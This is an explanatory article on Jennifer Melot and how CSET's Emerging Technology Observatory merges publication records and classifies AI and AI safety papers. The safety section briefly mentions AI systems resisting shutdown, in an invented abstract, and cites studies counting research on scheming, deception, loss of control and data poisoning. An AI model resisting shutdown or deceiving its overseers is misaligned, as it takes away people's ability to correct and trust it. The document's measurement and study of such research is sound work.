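# Jennifer Melot and CSET's measurement of AI and AI safety research

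## Jennifer Melot's work and the database behind the counts

Jennifer Melot is a software engineer who was technical lead of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project that publishes free data tools and datasets on technology research. ETO is part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, founded in 2019, that studies the security implications of AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. Much of CSET's work depends on counting publications to measure how many AI papers a country or company produces, how fast a subject is growing, and what share of AI research concerns safety (about 2%, by ETO's figures). Melot helped build the database used for those counts and co-authored papers on how to identify AI research in it.

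### Career and credited work

Melot studied computer science and linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She then worked on pronunciation modelling, data management and language technology testing at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in a group that served government sponsors. At CSET she was first a senior software engineer, automating data pipelines and designing user interfaces. She later became ETO's technical lead, managing a small engineering team and building pipelines and web applications, according to her speaker biography for the Airflow Summit conference, *Jennifer Melot*. She still held that post in February 2025, when she discussed the work on The Data Flowcast podcast in *Harnessing Airflow for Data-Driven Policy Research at CSET with Jennifer Melot* (2025). Her page on CSET's website, *Jennifer Melot*, now lists her among the centre's alumni.

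ETO's project lead, Zachary Arnold, has also left, but the observatory is still running. It has eight public tools, according to CSET's *Emerging Technology Observatory*, and was posting new analysis as late as 3 December 2026. In 2026 CSET also advertised, in *Data Scientist*, for someone to work on a new project to improve its publication data.

Besides counting papers, Melot worked on Chinese military procurement and AI regulation at CSET. With Ryan Fedasiuk and Ben Murphy she wrote *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), which examines how the Chinese military buys AI by analysing 343 AI-related equipment contracts from a pool of more than 66,000 procurement records. According to CSET, they estimated that the Chinese military likely spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. With Arnold, Schiff and eight others, Melot also wrote *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (2024),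 which presents a collection of AI laws, regulations and standards. AGORA held over 330 documents at launch, and teams from Purdue, MIT and Carnegie Mellon now help to expand it, according to ETO's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration*.

Many people built the database, which is called the Merged Academic Corpus ("the corpus"). ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus says that virtually everyone on CSET's data team contributed in some form. It credits Melot with article linkage (deciding which records describe the same work), metadata merging (settling on one title, year and so on for each work), data orchestration (making the many processing steps run in order) and documentation. Katherine Quinn and Ilya Rahkovsky share the credit for linkage and merging. James Dunham and Christian Schoeberl are credited with developing the article classifiers, which are statistical models that label whether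 an article belongs to a subject. ETO's *Documentation* of its research clusters, which are groups of related articles, also credits Melot with implementing the clustering pipeline, while others devised the method.

*Data Orchestration for Emerging Technology Analysis*, the slides from a conference talk (Melot, 2024), shows more clearly what "orchestration" involved. At the time, CSET ran 93 automated workflows, all in Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling data-processing jobs. The resulting tables often held hundreds of millions or billions of records. The data team had about 14 people, but its data engineering had started as a team of one. Linking articles could take days on a remote machine, and a connection held open for that long was unreliable, so the team let the job run in the background and leave an empty file in cloud storage when it finished. The next step waited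 for that file to appear, an arrangement Melot called "clunky".

### What a count of publications can show

A publication count measures how much research people have made public. It can show growth, the relative size of two fields, or which countries publish most on a subject, as long as the errors in the count are roughly the same for the things being compared. It is a poor measure of quality, because a minor workshop paper and a landmark result each add one, and it does not measure money, staff or effort.

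Such counts leave out secret and unpublished work. Military and commercial research may never appear in open sources, and ETO acknowledges that it can't know how much of it is hidden. A company that stopped publishing would therefore look the same in the data as one that had stopped doing research.

The amount of work behind one article may also be changing. *MELD* (2026) introduces a detector of AI-generated text and applies it to more than 1.3 million papers on arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The detector flags a passage if it scores higher than 99% of comparable text from 2016 to 2022. The flagged share rose from 4.1% in 2023 to 25.4% in January–July 2026. The predicted use was polishing or paraphrasing for most flagged passages and generation from scratch for fewer than 2%. If such help makes results easier to write up, it could explain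 some of the recent growth in paper counts, though the flagged share alone cannot establish that anyone publishes more because of it.

A count of one subject has a further source of error, since a classifier has to decide which articles belong. Two rates describe how well it does so. Precision is the share of articles labelled relevant that really are relevant. Recall is the share of truly relevant articles that the classifier finds. Suppose that a collection contains 100 articles on a subject, and that a classifier labels 80 articles as relevant, 60 of them correctly. Its precision P is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall R is 60/100, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two in a single figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

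F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything relevant (perfect recall, poor precision) or by labelling only a few obvious cases.

For someone who wants a total, though, recall divided by precision is more useful than F1, because it equals the number of articles the classifier counts divided by the actual number. In the example, the classifier counts 80 articles where there are 100, a ratio of 0.8. Wrongly included articles make up for some of the missed ones, so a classifier with precision and recall both at 60% would get the total exactly right even though two in five of the articles it included didn't belong.

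The same arithmetic can be applied to published counts. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024), which Melot co-authored, counted 507,828 cybersecurity publications since 2010 using a classifier with precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.75. If those rates hold across the whole corpus, the true number is about 540,000. For chip design and fabrication, with precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.73, the published count of about 1.2 million would correspond to a true number of about 1.4 million.

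### From raw records to articles

Before any classifier runs, CSET has to turn several overlapping databases into one list. ETO's documentation of the corpus names five sources:

- The Lens, a commercial database of scholarly works and patents
- OpenAlex, a large open database of research
- Semantic Scholar, another large open database, which also supplies full text
- arXiv, which supplies full text too
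- Papers with Code, a free site for machine learning articles and related resources

Automated pipelines collect new data from these sources every week, pausing when a supplier changes its format or a built-in check fails. The suppliers update their data at intervals ranging from daily to quarterly. The sources overlap heavily, partly by design. CSET explains in the notes to its public linking code, *Article Linking*, that other sources already cover arXiv well and that it keeps arXiv for the extra metadata.

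CSET counts articles, broadly defined to include preprints, working papers and even books. It excludes records that OpenAlex classes as datasets, peer reviews or grants, and records that Semantic Scholar classes as datasets, editorials, letters and comments, news or reviews. Each filter applies only to its own source, so a review article missing from the Semantic Scholar data can still enter through OpenAlex.

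The software then normalises the text to remove typographical differences. It converts variant forms of a character to a standard one, drops accents, and deletes HTML tags, punctuation, numbers and spaces. "Naïve Bayes, revisited" becomes "NaiveBayesrevisited", so a second record that lacks the accent and the comma will match it exactly.

The software then looks for duplicates. It treats two records as the same article if they pass any one of these tests:

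1. They agree on at least two of the following: normalised title, normalised abstract, list of references, and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a work).
2. They agree on one of those four, and also on either the year or the authors' normalised surnames.
3. They have the same year, and their titles and abstracts, joined together, have almost the same simhash. A simhash is a short fingerprint of a text, computed here from every run of three characters, and similar texts get similar fingerprints. The two may differ in at most two places.

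Blank fields never count as agreement. CSET also accepts links between databases that the suppliers themselves provide.

Any title, abstract or DOI that occurs more than 10 times is excluded before matching. Some recur across many unrelated records, usually because they are short or generic, and matching on a title like "Introduction" would link works that have nothing in common. ETO describes this rule as filtering out the whole article, whereas Aiken and colleagues and the notes to the code describe it as ignoring only the repeated value. If only the value is ignored, a record with a generic title can still match on its DOI.

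In a hypothetical example, two researchers, Okafor and Lindqvist, post a preprint in 2023 and present the finished paper at a conference in 2024. They keep the title but rewrite the abstract, add references and receive a new DOI. These rules would still merge the two records into one article because the title and surnames match. If they had also changed the title, only the surnames would match, and the corpus would contain two articles for the same work, one in each year.

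After merging records, CSET takes the title and abstract from the most recently published version and the year from the earliest. The paper by Okafor and Lindqvist would therefore count towards 2023, but a classifier would use its 2024 abstract. If sources disagree about the venue (the journal, conference or repository), CSET picks the name that comes last in dictionary order, a rule that ETO calls semi-arbitrary. The year matters far more for most counts. Dating papers by first appearance suits a field where preprints come out months before formal publication, but the yearly counts will differ from those based on conference or journal dates.

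The rules work less well when records lack metadata. For example, a Japanese journal article might appear in two databases. One record has the Japanese title, the authors' names in Japanese characters and the year. The other has an English translation of the title, the surnames in Latin letters, the year and a DOI. Neither has an abstract or references. Only the year matches, and the rules also require a matching title, abstract, reference list or DOI, so the article enters the corpus twice. ETO acknowledges that missing metadata and text in several languages are both weaknesses. Such duplicates affect AI counts less than total counts, because CSET's AI classifiers run only on records with an English title or abstract. The Japanese record inflates the total for all research but not the number of AI articles.

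The method can also wrongly merge records of different papers. Two unrelated papers with the same title and year would pass the second test even if their authors were different. Because normalisation deletes numbers, "Part 1" and "Part 2" of a study by the same authors would have the same normalised title and be merged. CSET chose its method after testing several variants on pairs of records that people had confirmed as true or false duplicates, but ETO's documentation doesn't report the method's precision or recall.

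Merging greatly reduces the totals. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes the corpus as of October 2020, when merging reduced 382.8 million records to 237.6 million unique documents. A count of the raw records would have been about 60% too high. At that time, records had to match on three of six fields to be merged. Two matching fields can now be enough, so the current rule merges records more readily.

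Merges can also change later. Each article has an identifier that links its source records. If a later run joins two articles, or an article loses one of its records, CSET issues a new identifier so that the classifiers and other later steps use current metadata. The article count for a past year can therefore shift slightly from one update to the next.

### Gaps in coverage

The corpus now holds over 280 million articles. ETO reports that 51% have no abstract, 25% have no venue and 21% have no author. A classifier that works from titles and abstracts can therefore use only the title for about half of them. The problem is probably smaller for actual research, because Rahkovsky and colleagues concluded that most records with no references, citations or author affiliations were likely not scientific articles. Gaps in the organisation data also complicate counts by country or company. 28% of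 the distinct organisations in the corpus have no country attached, and CSET does not group a firm's divisions under the parent, so "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" remain two organisations.

Data for recent years are incomplete because suppliers take time to add new publications. ETO's rule of thumb, which it calls conservative, is that the latest two years may be materially incomplete. As of December 2026, the figures for 2025 and 2026 are therefore provisional, and a dip at the end of a trend line may only reflect the delay. The delay distorts shares less than totals, as long as it affects the numerator and denominator equally.

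The loss of Chinese sources is harder to correct for. Earlier versions of the corpus covered Chinese journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China can no longer access them. ETO does not name the sources it lost, but the most likely is the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), which was part of the corpus in 2020. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90% of scholarly work published in China. CNKI cut Georgetown off from some of its databases in April 2023, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023).

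The published figures give a rough idea of the gap's size. In 2020 about 14% of the unique documents were in Chinese (33.5 million of 237.6 million, with some documents counted under more than one language). Today the most common title language after English is Japanese, at 5%, so Chinese titles make up at most 5%. Japanese has stayed at about 5% throughout, which suggests that the fall is specific to Chinese. The gap also affects AI counts, because many CNKI records carried English titles and abstracts that CSET's classifiers could have read. Comparisons of Chinese and American output using the present corpus will tend to understate China's, by an amount that outsiders can't easily measure.

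Other sources have come and gone too:

| Version | Sources | Size |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 (Rahkovsky and colleagues) | Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, Web of Science, CNKI | 237.6 million |
| December 2024 (Aiken and colleagues) | Web of Science, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code | over 260 million |
| Current documentation (ETO) | OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code | over 280 million |

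Web of Science, a commercial index of journals and conference papers, was in the corpus described by the December 2024 paper but is not on the current list. ETO's change log records an update to the underlying sources in October 2025. ETO may also be dropping Papers with Code. The site shut down in July 2025, though its data remain available, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*, and ETO omits it from the four sources named in its July 2026 cluster documentation. Losing a source does not necessarily shrink the corpus, because the large databases overlap so much, but it can change which abstracts and affiliations are available. Figures that CSET published in different years may therefore differ because the database changed, and a trend is more reliable when every point comes from the same version.

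Licences prevent CSET from releasing the corpus, but it publishes its linking code and its subject labels for the works in OpenAlex. CSET (2026) released the latest version of the labels on 25 May. Outside researchers can look up how CSET labelled a given paper and read the rules used to merge its records, but they cannot rerun the merge on the licensed data.

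## How AI papers are identified

After merging its records, CSET has to decide which articles are about AI, and that decision can change which country appears to lead. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, showed this with a simple model of national competition. For each year from 2010 to 2019 they took the 1% of AI articles with the most citations and calculated what share came from China, the United States and the European Union. They then noted the year in which China's share passed each of the others. Under CSET's own definition of AI, the answer depended on the part of the field:

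| Research area | China passes the EU | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision (software that interprets images) | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing (software that handles human language) | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

An analyst who looked only at AI as a whole would have missed the American lead in natural language processing. The crossover years are also based on few articles. CSET's definition covered 1.73 million articles over the decade, so the top 1% averages about 1,700 a year. A single subfield has far fewer, so a modest change in method can move a crossover by a year or more.

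### How much the definitions disagreed

Murdick and colleagues compared three ways of finding AI articles published since 2010. CSET's keyword search, with more than 100 terms, found 1.08 million. A hybrid method from the publisher Elsevier, which used machine learning to weigh its keywords, found 1.42 million. CSET's classifier found 1.73 million. Only 504,000 articles appeared in all three sets, or 18.8% of those that any method found. The overlap was higher among the most-cited 1%, but still only 32%.

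These differences affected published statistics on AI. The Elsevier method supplied figures for the 2019 AI Index, a widely read annual report. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory, launched in 2020, used another definition, based on subject categories in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large research database that has since closed. That definition covered 2.69 million articles, only 32% of which met CSET's definition.

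The results also depended on the database. Of the articles that CSET's classifier labelled as AI, Microsoft Academic Graph held 90%, Dimensions 65% and Web of Science 48%. The crossover years that Murdick and colleagues found differed by one to three years between databases. Each database also has a different top 1%, partly because it holds different articles and partly because it records different citations for the same ones. Web of Science listed fewer citations than Microsoft Academic Graph for 75% of the AI articles that appeared in both.

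Results could differ much more when two groups made all their choices separately. In 2019, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a Seattle research institute, projected that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 1% of AI articles in 2025. CSET estimated that this had happened in 2018. AI2 used Microsoft Academic Graph's "artificial intelligence" category, which overlapped with CSET's definition by only 29%. It also inferred countries partly from institutions' names and websites, and the two groups assigned different countries to 10% of articles. AI2 took its citation counts from one database, while CSET used the highest count in any of three and kept every article tied at the cut-off. Murdick and colleagues list these differences as possible reasons for the gap but do not measure how much each contributed.

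The rule for counting papers with authors in more than one country also varies. In the 2020 brief, a paper with authors in China and the United States counted for neither country. In ETO's Research Almanac, a tool that displays publication trends, such a paper counts once for each. Only 4% of the AI articles in the brief had authors in several countries, so the rule had a small effect on the totals there, but country shares are comparable only if they follow the same rule.

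### Learning the definition from arXiv

An expert could sort a few dozen papers by hand but not millions, according to ETO's *New features*. A written definition doesn't solve this, because someone still has to apply it to borderline cases, and the field keeps changing. Murdick and colleagues argued that a usable definition should draw regularly on the judgement of many practitioners, start from subfields with active research communities, and point to specific articles as examples.

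Authors choose subject labels when they post a preprint on arXiv, and volunteer editors confirm or correct them. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) used six of these labels to define AI: artificial intelligence, natural language processing (which arXiv calls "computation and language"), computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. Preprints with at least one of the six labels counted as examples of AI research, and the rest counted as counterexamples. There were about nine counterexamples for every example.

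They then trained SciBERT, a language model that AI2 had pre-trained on scientific papers, to predict the labels from titles and abstracts. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the real labels. The trained model can label articles in other databases that have no arXiv subject. CSET can also retrain it on new preprints, so the definition can be updated as the field changes without anyone rewriting a list of terms.

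On arXiv papers, the keyword search had precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.43, Elsevier's hybrid had 0.74 and 0.49, and SciBERT had 0.83 and 0.85. Dividing recall by precision shows how these errors would affect a count of AI papers. The keyword search would find 57% of the true number, the hybrid 66%, and SciBERT about 102%. The test favours SciBERT because it measures agreement with arXiv's labels, and only SciBERT was trained on them. The scores might be closer if they were judged by someone who defines AI differently and rejects some of those labels.

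The keyword search did worse on older papers because CSET compiled the terms in 2019, and they matched the vocabulary of that time better than that of 2010. In the brief, the classifier's F1 was 88% higher than that of the other methods for 2010–2014, but 47% higher for 2015–2019. This kind of error can create a false trend. Suppose researchers publish 10,000 AI papers every year, and a keyword search with constant precision finds 30% of the early ones and 45% of the later ones. Its count would rise by half even though the number of AI papers published each year stayed the same.

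When Dunham and colleagues trained a separate SciBERT model for each subject, F1 ranged from 0.59 for machine learning to 0.86. The machine learning label is probably harder to predict because all the other AI subjects use machine learning. This matters less when counting all AI papers, since a machine learning paper mistaken for computer vision still counts as AI.

In the paper's May 2020 revision, the combined model's precision was still 0.83 and its recall 0.85. In the abstract, Dunham and colleagues gave separate F1 scores only for natural language processing, computer vision and robotics, and these ranged from 0.75 to 0.86. They also listed a seventh label, for machine learning papers in arXiv's statistics section, and extended the method from Web of Science to Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph.

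### Why a good score on arXiv may not carry over

arXiv mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. A classifier trained there has seen little agriculture or clinical medicine, and may misjudge a paper that applies AI to crop disease or to hospital records. Dunham and colleagues acknowledged this gap and ran their classifier only on Web of Science categories that were likely to overlap with arXiv's subjects.

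Precision also depends on how common AI papers are. If 100 of 1,000 arXiv papers are about AI, the 2020 classifier's precision and recall imply that it would correctly label 85 of them and wrongly label about 17 of the other 900 as AI. In a broader collection where only 40 of 1,000 papers are about AI, the same error rates would give 34 correctly labelled AI papers and about 18 papers wrongly labelled as AI. Precision would fall from 83% to 65%, and the classifier would count 52 AI papers instead of 40. The real drop may be smaller, because a paper on medieval trade is easier to reject than one on statistics. Dunham and colleagues expected AI to be rarer in Web of Science than on arXiv, but they had no labelled Web of Science articles to measure the effect.

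They instead checked the subject models indirectly, by measuring how many articles in well-known journals and conferences each one labelled as relevant. The computer vision model labelled 99% of the *International Journal of Computer Vision* as relevant, the robotics model 99% of *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, and the language model 98–99% of papers at three language-processing conferences. Every model labelled 1% or less of the articles in chemistry and astronomy. These results show that the models classify obvious cases correctly, but they give little information about mixed journals, where most of the difficult decisions are. The general AI model was much less selective. It labelled 45% of the journal *Advanced Robotics* as AI, and without hand-labelled articles nobody could tell whether that was too many.

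An outside team later ran the missing kind of test on its own classifier. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* describes this classifier, which combines several models. The team checked it against hand-labelled Web of Science articles, and it found about 97% of the AI articles, with a precision of 0.92. These figures don't directly measure the accuracy of CSET's classifier, but they show that such a test is feasible and that high accuracy is possible outside arXiv.

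### The 2023 comparison

CSET returned to the question three years later. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, applied four methods to 72.6 million articles published since 2010:

- Keyword search used 104 English and 35 Chinese terms.
- Fields of study compared each article's text with text about academic fields, drawn from Wikipedia and the works it cites. An article counted as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three closest subfields.
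- The arXiv classifier was an updated version of the 2020 model.
- Research clusters are groups of articles linked by citations. If most of the articles in a cluster looked like AI, every article in it counted.

| Method | Articles labelled AI | Chinese affiliation | US affiliation | Recall on AI conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
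| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

Together, the four methods found about 5 million articles, but all four agreed on only about 595,000 of them, or 12%. The fields-of-study method and the arXiv classifier found almost the same number of articles, but only 56% of the articles found by either method were found by both.

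The American share barely changed between methods, while the Chinese share ranged from 35% to 44%. Chinese affiliations were 3.4 times as common as American ones under keyword search and 2.7 times as common under research clusters. Language probably explains part of the difference. The keyword search covered Chinese text, and 26% of its results had a Chinese title or abstract, against 19% for the classifier, which works only on English. Schoeberl and colleagues recommended using the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese text, accepting some inconsistency for better accuracy. Because its coverage of Chinese sources is incomplete, ETO limits the Research Almanac to articles with an English title or abstract and warns users not to draw firm conclusions from it about China's total output.

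The updated classifier has a precision of 89% and a recall of 87%, up from 83% and 85% for its predecessor. It uses SPECTER, a language model trained partly on the citations between papers. Schoeberl and colleagues credit the improvement to more training data, as the number of arXiv papers with AI labels had grown by 130%. But the test had also become easier, because AI papers made up about 16% of the new test set, compared with roughly 10% of arXiv in the 2020 paper. At the old classifier's error rates, that change alone would raise precision to about 89%. The change of language model seems to have contributed little. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained SciBERT and SPECTER on the same sample and got F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.88.

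Schoeberl and colleagues took 88,305 papers from 13 leading conferences and counted any paper that a method left out as a miss. Some of those omissions look correct, such as a study of the Silk Road online drug market presented at a conference on the World Wide Web. Others look like real errors, such as a paper on selection bias in causal inference from a major AI conference. The classifier's true recall on AI papers at these venues could therefore be higher than the measured 81%. But it had trained on many of the same papers, which would inflate the figure.

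Toney-Wails and colleagues repeated the conference test with a smaller set of about 51,000 papers, and the arXiv-trained classifier found 73% of them. It did worst on papers from the World Wide Web conference and SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval (the technology behind search engines), finding 21% at each. They also had OpenAI's GPT models of the time, now long superseded, label about 76,000 articles from all of science, and trained another SPECTER model on those labels. That model found 82% of the conference papers, including 59% of those from SIGIR.

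The test behind this gain measured only recall, because every paper in it counted as AI. A model that labelled everything as AI would have scored 100%, so the gain doesn't establish that the second model was better overall. When Toney-Wails and colleagues checked the second model against GPT's labels, its recall was 0.92 but its precision was only 0.70. A more inclusive definition of AI could account for much of its advantage.

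### Language models and chips

For some subjects, arXiv has no suitable label to learn from. In December 2024, Aiken and colleagues reported classifiers for three more subjects. They trained the one for cybersecurity on arXiv labels, as before. For research on the development of large language models and on chip design and fabrication, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a generative model from Google, with two prompts:

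1. The model reads an article's title and abstract and writes a one-sentence summary of its motivation, problem and methods.
2. The model reads that summary and decides whether the article is relevant to developing language models, to chip design and fabrication, or to neither.

This approach needs no training set. The researchers labelled a few papers by hand while they were writing the prompts, then a larger random sample to measure accuracy. The results cover articles published since 2010:

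| Subject | Precision | Recall | F1 | Articles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model development | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 58,764 |
| Chip design and fabrication | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1,198,381 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 507,828 |

At those rates, the true number of articles on language model development would be about 51,700. The perfect recall should be treated with some caution because it may rest on only a few articles. Articles on this topic are a small part of the literature, so a random sample may contain few of them.

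According to ETO's documentation of the corpus, even if Gemini classifies an article as language model research, CSET counts it as such only if it also carries the AI label. CSET counts an article as chip research only if chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science is among its three highest-scoring general subjects.

Other researchers now use similar methods. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also uses two successive prompts, but the first asks the model to copy the sentences about methods word for word, and the second asks whether those sentences mention AI. Copied sentences are easier to check against the abstract than a summary is. The question is also different, so a biology paper that uses an off-the-shelf neural network would pass, while a paper on the ethics of AI might not.

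ETO still describes the 2024 method as current. Separate SPECTER models label articles as AI, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics or cybersecurity if they were published since 2010 and have an English title or abstract. CSET then adds the AI label to any article labelled as vision, language processing or robotics. This step can only add articles, so the final AI labels may have somewhat higher recall and lower precision than the AI classifier alone. The documentation, whose last recorded change was in October 2025, still lists Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model used to label articles on language models and chips. By July 2026, ETO had switched to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview for a different task, writing the titles and summaries of research clusters. If CSET makes the same change for article labels, it will need to measure precision and recall again, because the 2024 figures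 apply only to the older model.

According to ETO, Melot designed and built the open dataset of these labels for works in OpenAlex. The dataset leaves the AI field blank for works with no English title or abstract. Treating those blanks as "not AI" understates AI's share of research, especially for countries that publish much of their work in other languages.

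## How AI safety papers are defined and detected

CSET could use arXiv's subject labels to learn what counts as AI, but arXiv has no label for AI safety. ETO therefore wrote its own definition, which CSET staff tested on real articles and revised several times. The resulting definition, published in ETO's *How we define 'AI safety research' in our tools* (2023), requires an article to focus on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use, with minimal adverse side effects.

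### What the definition covers

A system may do well on its test data and then fail in use, because the inputs are different or because someone attacks it. ETO's definition centres on that gap, and it normally includes research on:

- robustness, meaning reliable performance on unusual, corrupted or malicious inputs
- explainability, or showing why a system gave a particular output
- unwanted bias in AI systems or their data
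- reward specification, or stating a system's goal so that pursuing it has no unwanted results
- alignment with human values and intentions
- monitoring, control and testing of systems in use
- governance, user training and developer practices that affect how a system behaves

The list includes bias because ETO assumes, unless there is evidence otherwise, that designers don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates is therefore malfunctioning, just like a driverless car that kills someone.

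Side effects must follow directly from what a system does, so research on whether widespread AI might destabilise governments doesn't count as AI safety research. ETO also usually leaves out most privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, studies of the field itself, and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. A paper arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory for AI developers would probably not count, but a paper on a method for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably would. Most public policy research doesn't count either, because it tends to deal with developers' incentives rather than with the systems. The rule is to leave out articles whose relevance is unclear.

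Four invented abstracts show how this works:

| Abstract | AI safety? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads chest X-rays loses accuracy at hospitals with different scanners. We present a training method that halves the loss. | Yes | Robustness to changed conditions |
| Our new optimiser trains language models with 20% less computing power and improves scores on five benchmarks. | No | General efficiency, with benchmark gains as the main evidence |
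| We list ten open problems in preventing advanced AI systems from resisting shutdown. | Probably not | A research agenda |
| We train a medical chatbot without moving patient records between hospitals. The chatbot also reveals fewer patients' details in its answers. | Borderline | Privacy-preserving training is usually out, but revealing patients' details is a direct side effect of use |

Whether the chatbot paper counts as AI safety depends on which result a reader takes to be its main subject, and careful readers could disagree. The shutdown paper is about loss of control, so its exclusion is more surprising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda, might be excluded for the same reason.

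### The dispute over breadth

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a philosophical case for an even broader definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They see work on bias and work on catastrophic risk as continuous, and think people should judge each project by how much harm it could prevent rather than by the tradition it comes from. Their definition would include work on privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power, much of which ETO leaves out.

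*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that if people equate safety with existential risk, researchers with other motives may stay away, and those who doubt such risks may resist safety measures altogether. It reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. That finding partly reflects the search, which looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and did not cover online forums such as LessWrong, where some AI safety communities do much of their writing.

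The main objection to a broad definition is that it groups together work with very different aims. The notable groups of safety papers highlighted in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covered data poisoning (tampering with training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike the training data. Little in this list concerns AI systems escaping human control. Broadening the term "AI safety" beyond existential risk has drawn both criticism and praise within the field, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024).

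Safety and ethics researchers also tend to work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. A total that combines the two could therefore grow even if only one of them did. But Roytburg and Miller counted robustness as safety, so their result doesn't show whether robustness researchers are similarly separated from those who study loss of control.

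Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, show how much the definition of safety affects which papers count. They used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers, and limited safety to work on highly capable systems, including misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They put fairness in an ethics class, and robustness and explanation for narrower systems in a reliability class. Of the 1,882 papers they looked up that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27% were safety under the narrower definition, while 31% were reliability, 10% ethics and 32% general machine learning. Agreement between the two studies was much higher on ethics, at 81%.

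Even a narrow definition doesn't isolate research on loss of control. Of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety, only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a similar method on three large conferences, and its figures for the same four subjects total 101 of 2,328 safety papers (4.3%). The two studies covered different venues and years, but they may also have judged papers differently, and the 2026 post calls the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects fuzzy. Both studies also gave each paper one main subject, so a paper on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) would count only as interpretability, even if its purpose was to detect deception.

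*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also took a narrow approach, covering only research on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. It found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over two and a half years. Robustness was still one of its categories. Some overlap between research on present-day chatbots and much more capable future systems is unavoidable, because the same technique can protect both.

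ETO acknowledges that its definition is "broad by design" and warns that users with a more specific idea of safety may be looking at figures for different research than they have in mind. The count is useful for judging how much research aims to make AI dependable and fair. Each article gets a single yes-or-no label, so a narrower count, such as one of research on loss of control, would require sorting the flagged articles again.

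### How the classifier learned the definition

CSET used a simpler method for the earlier *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searching for keywords on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It had to leave out "distributional shift", a central safety term, because researchers use it throughout machine learning.

For the broader definition, ETO used weak supervision, which trains a classifier on labels produced by many imperfect rules instead of by people reading each article. ETO describes the process in its documentation of the corpus:

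1. Staff gathered articles that might concern safety, including AI articles from the corpus and recent papers from safety-related conferences, workshops and online repositories. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 and labelled each one as relevant or not.
2. They added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and divided the whole collection into 15% for development, 15% for validation and 70% for training.
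3. Using the development set, they wrote 83 labelling rules. Of these, 69 looked for words, text patterns or date ranges in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. The other 14 checked whether an article belonged to a group of similar texts. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%.
4. Software combined the rules' outputs into one "weak" label for each article.
5. ETO trained a logistic regression model on the weak labels. This kind of model gives each feature of an article a weight, adds the weights up and converts the sum into a probability.
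6. It compared the model's predictions with staff labels in the validation set, then ran the model on all English-language AI articles in the corpus.

The fourth step, which combines the rules' labels, is the unusual one. One rule might label an article as safety because it mentions "adversarial examples", while another labels it as not safety because it appeared in a hardware journal, and a third finds nothing relevant and gives no label. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, without needing the correct answers. A majority vote would treat reliable and poor rules equally. *Snorkel* also allows for rules that tend to make the same mistakes, so that near-copies don't count as independent evidence. ETO used Snorkel Flow, a platform for this kind of training.

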